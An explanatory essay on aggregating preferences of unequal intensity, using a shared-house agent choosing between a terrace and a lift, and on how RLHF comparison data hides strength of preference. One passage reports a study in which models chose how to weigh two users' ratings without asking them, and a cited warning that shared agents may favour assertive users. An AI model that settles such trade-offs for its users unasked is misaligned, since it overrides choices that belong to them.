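# Aggregating preferences of unequal intensity in collective AI decisions

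## One decision for people who care unequally

Preference aggregation means combining the preferences of several people into one decision. A family does it when choosing a holiday, and a company does it when training a chatbot on the judgements of thousands of people. Social choice theory is the study of such procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, and its modern growth to the economist Kenneth Arrow and others in the twentieth century.

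In much of the theory, each person ranks the options and a rule combines the rankings. Rankings leave out preference intensity, meaning how much more a person wants one option than another. This omission matters most when the whole group has to live with a single outcome, because a member with a lot at stake cannot arrange an alternative. People also bring unequal money, time and bargaining power to a shared decision, and observers can mistake a large budget for a strong preference.

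### A house with five residents

For example, an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on people's behalf) might manage a shared house with five residents and have money for one project. It must choose between a terrace, a lift, and a stairlift with a small terrace. Only two of the residents struggle with the stairs.

The table shows each plan's utility for each resident, a number for how much the plan is worth to that person, where doing nothing is 0. We assume for now that all five residents' utilities are on the same scale, so a 4 is the same size of gain for each of them.

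| Plan | Each of the three who manage the stairs | Each of the two who struggle with the stairs | Total for the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrace | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Lift | 1 | 10 | 23 |
| Stairlift with small terrace | 3 | 5 | 19 |

Three residents put the terrace first and two put the lift first, so the terrace wins a majority vote 3 to 2. It also beats the stairlift 3 to 2 in a pairwise vote. Yet the terrace has the lowest total of the three plans and the lift has the highest. If the residents chose the lift instead of the terrace, the three who manage the stairs would lose 3 units each (9 in all), and the other two would gain 9 each (18 in all).

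In a second house next door, two residents find the stairs only mildly annoying. For each of them the terrace is still worth 1, but the lift is worth 3 and the stairlift plan 2. The totals become 14 for the terrace, 9 for the lift and 13 for the stairlift plan, so the terrace now has the highest total. The residents would still fill in the same ballots as those in the first house. A rule that uses only the ballots, without any randomness, must therefore choose the same plan for both houses, and in at least one of them it will miss the plan with the highest total. Counting the ballots differently cannot help, because they do not record the difference between a value of 3 and a value of 10.

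There are still respectable arguments for majority rule. Kenneth May, a mathematician, proved in 1952 that between two options it is the only rule that works for every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when someone switches sides. If every voter gains the same amount from getting their way, majority rule also produces the highest total utility, since it leaves the fewest people on the losing side. But when voters' stakes differ, the highest total comes from weighting each person's vote in proportion to their stake, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person's stake is the difference in utility, for them, between the two options. In a vote between the terrace and the lift, the three terrace supporters have a stake of 3 each and the two lift supporters have a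 stake of 9 each, so the lift wins by 18 to 9.

### From rankings to numbers

To weight votes by stakes, the agent needs more than each person's ranking of the options. A ranking gives only ordinal information. Numbers can represent it, but only their order matters. If a resident likes the terrace best and the lift least, the values 4, 3 and 1 represent that ranking as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. With cardinal utility, the differences between the numbers also matter, because they measure how strongly the person prefers one option to another.

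In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out a way to find such numbers, building on Frank Ramsey's 1926 idea of looking at which gambles a person would take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. They can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff is adjusted until they like both options equally. If that chance is three-quarters, Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

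The house agent could question the residents in the same way. A resident who struggles with the stairs would be indifferent between the stairlift plan for certain and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of the lift and a 5/9 chance of the terrace, because 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 1 = 5. One of the other three would be indifferent between the stairlift plan for certain and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of the terrace and a 1/3 chance of the lift, because 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3.

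Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind exist whenever a person's preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions, and that these preferences determine the numbers except for their zero and unit. If a utility *u* fits a person's choices, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit can both describe the same temperatures.

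This freedom is harmless when one person is deciding, but it is a serious problem for a group. If we multiply the numbers of the three residents who manage the stairs by ten, each of them would still accept and refuse exactly the same gambles. But the totals become 122 for the terrace, 50 for the lift and 100 for the stairlift plan, so the terrace wins. Setting "doing nothing" at 0 for everybody does not prevent this, because the size of each person's unit is still arbitrary. Two people can give identical answers about the holidays even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. The lift's win therefore depends on an extra assumption, that the numbers in the table share a common scale.

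### The same residents under different rules

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns the preferences of several people into one decision or ranking. Even a very simple decision allows a great many rules. When five people vote between two options, 32 patterns of votes can occur, and a rule may assign each pattern to one option, to the other or to a tie. That makes 3³² possible rules, or almost two quadrillion.

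Most of those are absurd, but sensible rules disagree as well. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each rank a different option first, using the same voter rankings. Arrow had shown that, with three or more options, no rule that works from rankings alone meets five conditions that each look reasonable.

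Rules that use cardinal utilities can still select different plans. The utilitarian sum, the total of all members' utilities, selects the lift. A rule that compares plans only by the utility of their least satisfied resident selects the stairlift plan, where that utility is 3, against 1 under either alternative. Majority rule selects the third plan, so each plan is selected by one of the three rules.

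### Caring more and having more

So far the residents differ only in how much they value the plans. Suppose now that one of the terrace supporters is rich or very good at arguing. Her utility for the terrace is still 4, but she has more resources, meaning ways to influence the decision, and a poorly designed procedure will count those resources as intensity.

The obvious way to compare how strongly residents care is to ask what they would pay for each plan, but their answers depend on how much money they have as well as on what they want. *Wasting Away in Paretoville* (Heinzerling, 2007) discusses a case in which poor people would be willing to pay $120 for health insurance but are able to pay only $60, and objects to conflating willingness to pay with ability to pay. More generally, richer people will often pay more for the same good, other things equal, so adding up payments gives their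 utility extra weight. The forum post *Issues with using willingness to pay as a primary tool* credits this argument to Oren Bar-Gill, a professor of economics and law at Harvard, whose *Willingness to Pay* observes that the measure still strongly influences public policy through cost-benefit analysis.

Resources also affect the outcome through the fallback, which is what each party gets if the group reaches no agreement. A terrace supporter with another flat lined up can threaten to leave. The two residents who struggle with the stairs may have nowhere else to go, so bargaining can get them a worse deal precisely because they need the lift so much. Intensity and a bad fallback are easy to confuse. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a test of AI negotiators, combines them in its "weak" house buyer, whose family wants a house as soon as possible (intensity) and has no other seller in sight (a bad fallback).

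The remaining way to gain influence is to have more time or a better agent to argue one's case. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of a better agent. In it, 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings, and in some runs chance decided whether a person got a stronger or a weaker model. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and the same buyer, sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did, though nobody's wishes had changed between the runs. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more for an item as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated both models' deals as equally fair. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller gap in simulated consumer sales, with buyers who relied on weak agents paying roughly 2% more. Outside markets, Anthis,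 Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran almost 6,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people divided a budget. Agents told to write longer messages pulled the result closer to what their person wanted.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with resources might come to dominate others through their agents, but leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequalities. Those inequalities are considerable. For example, a resident with free evenings could always out-talk one with two jobs.

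The resources people spend can still be some evidence of how much they care. Someone who spends an evening writing to the house agent probably does care, and if all five residents had the same number of free evenings, the hours they spent would be a fair clue to intensity. A group may also want contributions to count, as shareholders do when they vote by the share. But it is a mistake to let resources affect the result unnoticed and then call it a measure of need.

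### Where AI systems aggregate

AI systems combine people's preferences at three points. The first is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask many people which of two answers is better and tune a model towards the answers they favour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that where the judges disagree about what is desirable, this is preference aggregation, not just estimation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls it an implicit social choice, because the training compresses varied judgements into a single score or a single way of behaving. The second point is the written rules of conduct, or "constitution", that a developer trains a model to follow. Halpern and colleagues note that the constitution is itself a product of aggregation, and somebody must still settle conflicts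 between its principles. The third is the agent that acts for people, whether each person has their own or several share one, as in the house. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train most models as if there were only one user to please. Their paper defines the shared agent's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, but the weights have to come from outside the formula. It also warns that without an explicit rule for conflicts, a model may favour whoever words a request most assertively.

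A shared agent will usually pick a plan without asking how to weigh its users' preferences. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two users' ratings of five options, in cases where one option had the highest total rating and another was best for the less satisfied user. When the prompt only requested a joint recommendation, the models named one option 93 to 98% of the time without first asking how to trade the ratings off. On made-up ratings, the recommended option had the highest total in 95.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations, 59.2% of Qwen 3.6 Plus's and 43.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's. All three models applied either rule without error when the prompt specified it, so lack of skill cannot explain these differences. The models did not have settled rules of their own either, since repeating an identical prompt changed the chosen option in 8 to 20% of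 cases. The problem was easy to fix, at least with two users and clear numerical ratings. When the users said that the choice of trade-off was theirs, the models almost always laid out the alternatives and asked.

### The choices in order

Whoever sets up the house agent must therefore make some decisions before the agent looks at any plans, and the later decisions depend on the earlier ones.

1. Should strong preferences count for more at all? The residents might hold to one person, one vote, knowing that in their house it means giving up 9 units of total utility.
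2. If strength counts, how will the agent measure it? It could ask about gambles, collect ratings, or watch what people give up to get their way.
3. How will it put five people's numbers on one scale? Multiplying three residents' utilities by ten was enough to replace the lift with the terrace.
4. Which rule will combine the numbers? The sum favours the lift, and concern for the worst-off resident favours the stairlift plan.
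5. Will the residents vote or bargain, and which differences in money, fallback and representation may affect the result?
6. What will keep people honest? If the agent adds up whatever numbers it receives, one terrace supporter who reports 14 in place of 4 raises the terrace's total to 24, and the lift, at 23, loses.

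## Deciding whether strong preferences should count for more

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl raised the house agent's first question, which is what should happen when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a large minority strongly prefers another. Dahl thought that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation", meaning majority rule. The terrace vote is such a case because three residents with 3 units at stake outvote two residents with 9.

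In *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, Kendall and Carey (1968) describe two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four don't much mind, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and wants only to sit and chat. Letting him have his way seems fair and also avoids a quarrel, but these are separate reasons. Kendall and Carey complain that Dahl gave no ethical ground for siding with an intense minority and appealed to stability instead. If stability is the reason, a resident who would slam doors for a month over the terrace deserves as much consideration as one who can't reach the bathroom. Kendall and Carey deny that a preference should prevail just because it is intense.

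According to the study notes in Wikisum's *Dahl*, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem, and that shared values protect minorities better than institutions do. Giving every US state two senators, for example, helps people in small states whether or not they feel strongly. The house agent has an easier job than the writers of a constitution, because it serves five people and can ask each of them.

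### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue on ethical grounds that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes. They measure stakes by how much the decision affects how well people's lives go, so feeling strongly is not enough to justify more power. One person, one vote is the right rule when stakes are roughly equal, as they think is plausible in national elections. Someone with no stake gets no say, so the neighbours have no vote on the lift.

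People usually defend equal votes as a sign of equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this defense rests on an unstated assumption of equal stakes. When stakes are very unequal, they argue, equal votes let people who are barely affected overrule people who are deeply affected, which is also disrespectful. They add that people have more control over their own lives if they have the most power over the decisions that affect them most.

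The theorem that stake-weighted votes produce the highest total also allows extra priority for the badly off. Let *I*(*x*) be a person's well-being under option *x*. The group picks a function *f* that rises ever more slowly, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, each person's vote has weight |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|. If everyone votes for their own interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*), because each side's weights add up to what its members would lose in *f*(*I*) if the other option won. This weighting also rules out cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

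We can apply this to the house by treating the utilities in the table as well-being. With no extra priority for the badly off, the lift beats the stairlift plan by 10 to 6. If *f* is the square root, the stairlift plan beats the lift by 2.20 to 1.85, because the lift leaves three residents with only 1 each, and it beats the terrace by 2.47 to 0.80. The residents must therefore decide how much priority to give the worse-off before they can choose a plan "in proportion to stakes".

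Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting is useful even when the stakes are already known, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option they want. For example, the agent might know that two residents have trouble with the stairs, but not whether they would put up with months of building work.

Weighted voting requires somebody to set the weights, which is its weak point. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would take them from a theory of social justice, so people who disagree about justice will disagree about the weights. Even theorists who favour weighted votes disagree about the method. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections, and they defend another. A resident may also dislike having her vote count triple because of an official assessment of her knee problems.

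The best case for equal votes is that they give everyone the same public status and don't require anyone to rank the housemates' needs. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* notes that political theorists widely consider equal weight for each person's opinion the defining feature of democracy. Equal votes can also reflect stakes a little, because people who don't care may not vote. If two of the three terrace supporters skip the vote, the lift wins 2 to 1. But if all three vote, the two residents who struggle with the stairs can lose every vote about the stairs for as long as they live there.

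Weighted votes, like equal ones, leave the losing side with nothing. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and it makes a case for randomness in algorithmic decisions. In the house, a lottery weighted by stakes would give the lift a 2/3 chance and the terrace a 1/3 chance. Giving the terrace supporters that chance would lower the average total from 23 units to 20.

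### Wanting the lift and needing it

Suppose the two residents climb the stairs easily but badly want a private lift as a luxury. They would accept the same gambles as before, so their utility for the lift is still 10, and the lift still has the highest utilitarian sum. Most people would think their claim was now much weaker.

In "Preference and Urgency" (1975), the philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that a person's claim on others depends on how important the benefit is by a standard they can share, not on how strongly the person wants it. For example, a man might go without decent food to build a monument to his god. Even if other people have a duty to help him eat, it does not follow that they have an equally strong duty to help with the monument, though he wants the monument more.

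Ronald Dworkin made a related objection in 1981. He imagined Louis, who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste in a society that gives everyone equal welfare. Louis then needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied, and they have to pay for it. Dworkin preferred to give people equal resources and let them bear the cost of their own tastes, with separate compensation for disabilities. By that standard, two residents who crave luxury can spend their own shares of the budget on a lift but have no claim on the other three shares. G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that people can't always help having expensive tastes. For example, someone who loves photography and hates fishing may just be unlucky that cameras cost more than fishing rods.

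Felt desire can also be too weak. After ten years of avoiding the upper floor, the two residents might have stopped hoping to use it and honestly value the lift at only 3 and the stairlift plan at 2. These are the same numbers as in the house next door, where the stairs are only mildly annoying and the terrace has the highest total. The agent therefore can't tell from the numbers which of the two houses it is in, even if they measure desire accurately.

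Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain why better information won't always correct them. If a resident wrongly believes a lift would be noisy, the agent can ask what she would want if she knew the facts. But a resident who has adapted may already know the facts. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call the problem "particularly difficult" and give the example of women who support decisions that keep them subordinate. Overriding such choices would disregard the women's judgement, but accepting them could prolong the harm.

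The table shows whether the terrace or the lift would win a vote if each person's vote were weighted by felt desire, stake or need. It assumes that a luxury lift would improve the two residents' lives only as much as a utility of 3 suggests. Only help with the stairs counts as a need here.

| The two residents who want the lift | Weight by desire | Weight by stake | Weight by need |
|---|---|---|---|
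| Struggle with the stairs and report 10 | Lift | Lift | Lift |
| Climb easily but crave luxury and report 10 | Lift | Terrace | No verdict |
| Struggle but have given up hope and report 3 | Terrace | Lift | Lift |
| Struggle and report 10, but face seven terrace supporters | Terrace | Terrace | Lift |

In the last row, need and total stake favor different options. Seven people who each lose 3 units have more at stake together (21) than two people who each gain 9 (18). If only need counted, the lift would win against any number of terrace supporters.

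For the house, weighting preferences by what each person has at stake seems most sensible, perhaps with a guarantee that everyone can reach a bathroom. The agent can check facts, such as who needs help with the stairs, without judging anyone's whole way of life, though this gets much harder with thousands of strangers.

### Preferences a group might refuse to count

Strong preferences can cause trouble even when they are genuine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. A sixth resident might move in and want to turn the lounge into a wine cellar, which is worth 100 to the newcomer and −5 to each of the other five, for a total of 75. The newcomer gets nothing from the other plans, so the lift's total remains 23 and the cellar wins.

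One response is to limit how much a decision may harm anyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia, 2026) derives ways to maximise total utility subject to limits on the harm to individuals or groups. If the house refuses any project that leaves someone more than 2 units worse off than doing nothing, it must reject the cellar. But if the cellar used up only the budget and not the lounge, the other five residents would get 0, which is no worse than doing nothing, and the cellar would win by 100 to 23. Taking the square root of each resident's score wouldn't quite be enough either, since the cellar would still win by 10 to 9.67. To stop the newcomer from winning every year, the house needs to cap each person's weight or give each person a right to a share of the budget.

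Other preferences are objectionable because of what they are about. Suppose the three terrace supporters dislike their housemates, and each would get 4 extra units from watching them struggle upstairs. The terrace's total would rise from 14 to 26, and it would beat the lift. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that a utilitarian should leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, because utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone and so can't require us to help one person hurt another.

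Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what someone will have or do themselves, from external preferences, about what other people will have or do. He objected to counting external preferences, whether kind or cruel. If a terrace supporter adds 5 to the lift for her friends' sake, their interests count more than once, and people with fewer friends lose out. A family might welcome that, but a public service should be more wary, because popular people would get better treatment.

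If the agent receives only the number 8, it can't exclude spite, so it has to ask for reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chatbot training. A user wrote a nonsense sentence, and a judge preferred the longer of two polite replies. The judge wrote that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Without that explanation, an observer might have guessed that the judge liked the extra detail. People can give false reasons, though, and a spiteful resident will probably claim to love terraces.

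### Whether AI should follow preferences at all

Some researchers conclude from these problems that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from their values, reasons and circumstances, so preferences are evidence of what matters rather than the thing to maximise. They also question Harsanyi's theorem, a standard argument for adding up utilities, because it assumes that a utility function can represent everything a person cares about.

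Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who judge chatbot answers often aren't reporting their own wishes. A judge asked which answer is less harmful applies a standard of harm. If most judges don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, giving them all equal weight will produce a harmful model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing judges from among the people whom the harm would affect most, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. They still take stakes and intensity into account, even though they reject total preference satisfaction as the goal.

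They instead want the people concerned to negotiate standards for each kind of AI system. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, likewise argue that AI systems should follow principles that come from fair processes. In their view, following human intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless" is not enough, because those aims give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects.

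But people who accept the same principles can still want different things. The five residents might all agree that the agent must be honest, stay within the budget and treat everyone with respect, and all three building plans satisfy these principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest two remedies for cases where people can't agree. Each party could use its own AI system, which works if the systems barely affect anyone else, but the residents can build only one project. Or the agent could work out what the residents *would* agree to, but it would then face the original question, because it would have to estimate whether they would accept three losses of 3 units for the sake of two gains of 9.

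Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject aggregated preferences more firmly. They want AI systems to be as competent as possible within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the public prefers. This would rightly stop an agent from lying to please a majority. But they still need rules for clashes between their principles, and they leave people free to make different trade-offs within the limits, such as the choice between a terrace and a lift.

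Better procedures also leave open whether strong preferences should count for more. Bell and colleagues use people's reasons to draft principles for a chatbot, then score the drafts and keep the best, so somebody has to choose the scoring method. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, want people to be able to contest an AI system's decisions and obtain a remedy. That would help a resident whose needs the agent had misjudged, but whoever hears her appeal must still weigh her needs against the other residents' wishes.

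### What the designer has to write down

The designer should first list whose interests count. In the house, that might include a resident's child or future tenants as well as the five people who can vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that a suitable trustee should speak for anyone who can't represent themselves, with power to match that person's stake.

A rule that excludes "antisocial preferences" is too vague for an agent to apply. A usable rule would exclude, for example, pleasure at another resident's difficulty, and would specify what evidence the agent needs before it discounts someone's answer. It should also specify whether concern for a friend counts.

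Finally, the designer must choose whether to weight preferences by how strongly people hold them, how much people stand to gain or lose, or how much they need the outcome, or to weight everyone equally. The designer should also decide at this stage whether to give the badly off extra priority, set a guaranteed minimum, or cap any one person's influence. If need counts, the designer should specify what evidence will establish it, such as a doctor's letter or a test of how well someone climbs stairs, before anyone knows which plan that evidence will favour.

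## Measuring how strongly each person prefers

If the residents decide that strength of preference should count, the house agent needs a number for how much each of them wants each plan. It can ask them about gambles or payments, have them rate or compare plans, or time their answers. All of these methods also measure something else, such as caution, wealth or reading speed.

### Gambles, ratings and payments

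Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of asking which gambles a person would accept works imperfectly on real people. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people bets to take or refuse. If someone took a bet about half the time, the experimenters assumed that the person was indifferent between taking and refusing it, and they used these bets to estimate the person's utilities. On the other bets, people didn't always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but they chose it more often when the difference in utility was larger.

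The main problem with gambles is that the answers also depend on how a person feels about risk. In the earlier example, a resident who struggles with the stairs would swap the stairlift plan for a 4/9 chance of the lift and otherwise the terrace. If she hates risking her mobility, she might insist on a 7/9 chance. The agent would then value the stairlift plan at 7/9 × 10 + 2/9 × 1 = 8 for her, when it should be 5. The 8 is useful for predicting which risks she would accept, but it overstates how much the stairlift would help her.

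Ratings are quicker. The agent can ask each resident to score every plan from 0 to 10 and treat the differences between scores as strengths of preference. Projects that collect public input on AI behaviour, such as CoVal, use ratings too. But a one-point difference can mean different things to different residents. One resident may spread her scores from 0 to 10 while another with the same feelings stays between 6 and 8. The scale also stops at 10, so a resident who has given the lift a 10 can't show that she would like a ground-floor bathroom twice as much.

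Willingness to pay mixes intensity with wealth, as noted earlier, and a formula shows how. Let Δ*u* be the utility a person gains from getting her preferred plan, and let *λ* be her marginal utility of money, meaning the utility of one extra dollar to her. She will pay up to the point where the loss of money cancels the gain, so for sums small enough not to change *λ* much:

willingness to pay = Δ*u* / *λ*

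An extra dollar usually matters less to rich people, so *λ* is smaller for them. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.01 units of utility to each of the three terrace supporters and 0.05 to each of the other two residents, who are poorer. Each terrace supporter would pay 3/0.01 = $300 to get the terrace instead of the lift, and each of the other two would pay 9/0.05 = $180 to get the lift instead. The terrace therefore wins on total payments, $900 to $360, although the lift wins on total utility gain, 18 to 9. If the two poorer residents had as much money as the others, they would pay $900 each and the lift would win by $1,800 to $900.

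The agent could correct for this by multiplying each payment by that person's *λ*, but it would then need to know how much a dollar matters to one resident compared with another. It doesn't need to know this to compare one person's wishes with each other. A terrace supporter who would pay $400 for the terrace and $100 for the lift values the terrace four times as much as the lift, however rich she is.

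### What repeated comparisons reveal

The pairwise comparisons that developers collect for RLHF are easier for people to answer. The usual way to get from such choices to utilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *u*(*y*) and *u*(*z*) are a person's utilities for two options, the chance that the person chooses *y* is

P(*y* over *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*)))

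Equal utilities give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95% and a lead of 8 gives 99.97%.

If one person answers the same question enough times, the agent can use the formula in reverse to estimate their lead from their choices. If a resident picks the terrace over the lift 19 times out of 20, her lead for the terrace is ln(19/1), or about 2.9. This works badly for strong preferences, because someone with a lead of 8 would pick the other option only once in about 3,000 tries, and someone with a lead of 9 only once in about 8,000. Nobody will answer the same question 8,000 times, and people remember their earlier answers. The agent could instead use a chain of intermediate plans, each only slightly better than the last, and add up the leads between neighbouring plans.

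The formula also assumes everybody is equally erratic. A careful person picks her favourite more reliably than a careless one, so she will seem to care more. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that the kind of randomness matters, and that without some assumption about it, nothing can be inferred about preferences from choices. For example, a resident might prefer the terrace by 1 on the 60% of days when her knees feel fine, and the lift by 9 on the other 40%, when they hurt. She will pick the terrace 60% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula will put it ahead by about 0.4, but on average the lift is better for her by 3.

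### One answer from each stranger

The datasets used to train chatbots rarely contain repeated answers to the same question. They pool comparisons from many people, often without recording who gave which answer, and developers then fit one set of utilities to all of them. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer *y* to answer *z* by 3 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer *z* by 8. The average utility difference is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 8 = −1.4, so *z* is better on average. But the first group chooses *y* in 95% of its comparisons and the second group almost never does, so *y* wins 57% of comparisons overall.

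In a second population, everyone prefers *y* by 0.29. Here *y* also wins 57% of comparisons, but this time it is better on average. The two populations cannot be distinguished with any amount of this kind of data, because both would produce the same 57%.

The table shows what a developer would see in each population after asking people for slightly more information. The calculations use the Bradley–Terry model, with the drift-diffusion model (explained below) for the last row. The three-way choice adds a compromise answer whose utility is halfway between *y* and *z* for everyone.

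| | 60% prefer *y* by 3, 40% prefer *z* by 8 | Everyone prefers *y* by 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Better on average | *z*, by 1.4 | *y*, by 0.29 |
| *y* wins a single comparison | 57% | 57% |
| A person asked twice gives the same answer both times | 95% | 51% |
| A person offered all three answers picks the compromise | 11% | 33% |
| Average response time, in the model's units | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Single comparisons fail to measure how strongly each person prefers an option because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. Going from no preference to a lead of 3 raises the chance of choosing *y* by 45 percentage points, but going from 3 to 8 adds less than 5. Halpern and colleagues explain that average utility can't be determined whenever the curve linking utility to choice isn't a straight line, even with only two options. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains the same impossibility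 result for anonymous preference data. According to *The Sign Estimator*, the standard way of fitting such data can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. A later section covers how much this can reduce the welfare a trained model achieves.

### Asking each person a little more

The simplest addition is to let people say whether an answer is "much better" or only "slightly better". Almost everyone in the divided population would say "much better", while almost nobody in the other population would. Developers already use such grades. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions two methods from HelpSteer2-Preference. One trains the model to score the two answers further apart when the preference is strong, and the other gives strong preferences more weight in training.

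People can also say that they have no preference. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. If people have to pick a side, a 50/50 result could mean that half the population firmly disagrees with the other half or that nobody cares. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how forced choices create this ambiguity by hiding answers that were never really "yes" or "no".

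Grades share the weakness of ratings, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". People also give up nothing by stating a strong preference, so some voting systems give each person a limited number of votes to allocate.

A developer could also ask each person for two comparisons. In the table, people in the divided population give the same answer twice 95% of the time because they have firm views, while the others answer almost at random. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two comparisons per person, on varied questions, reveal the full distribution of preferences in a population. One graded comparison per person is also enough, for almost any threshold between "strong" and "weak".

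Ge and colleagues also prove that a single comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. This doesn't contradict the example above, because their model assumes that people differ in what they care about but not in how much they care overall. It describes each person by a list of weights on the features of an answer, such as length or politeness, and scales every list to norm 1. If only one feature separated *y* from *z*, the 60% would count as +1 each and the 40% as −1 each, so *y* would win because the scaling removes the difference in intensity that made *z* better.

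Their two-comparison result is still useful for seeing how divided a population is and avoiding options that some people love and others hate. But it rests on the same scaling, and they prove it without testing it on data. It could also require many people. For an average or a simple measure of spread, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, *d*. For finer detail, such as whether opinion is lopsided, their guarantee requires a number that grows like *d*¹¹ with two comparisons per person, or *d*² with three. The developer must also know which answers came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that datasets typically drop this information, though a random label for each person would be enough to keep it.

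Another approach is to show people three answers and ask which is best. In the table, a third of the nearly indifferent population picks the compromise, but few people with strong views do. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one such choice per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences. They call these answers "ternary", meaning that people choose among three options, not that they can declare a tie.

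Like Ge and colleagues, they describe people by weights on known features, but they let the weights be any size, so some people can care more overall. For this to work, everyone must be equally erratic, and the answers offered must vary widely without depending on who sees them. Some choices must be between nearly identical answers, because the curve is nearly flat where preferences are strong, so making them stronger barely changes what people choose. If the 40% in the example preferred *z* by 20 instead of 8, the percentages in the table would stay the same after rounding, although *z* would now be better on average by 6.2.

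Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person chose once between two or three phrases, such as "act wild and crazy". The researchers then sorted the people into types and trained a model for each type. With three-way choices, the models predicted the preferences of the two opposite types with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% with two-way choices. Accuracy for the third type fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true types and much more data reached 71 to 77%, so one three-way choice per person recovered only a small part of what could be learned.

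*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses preferences from real people. It assumes that utilities follow a bell curve across the population and that some are correlated. For example, people who like the first *Kill Bill* film tend to like the second. Comparisons of two options can't reveal these correlations, because infinitely many correlation patterns fit the same results, but asking people to pick the best of three options can.

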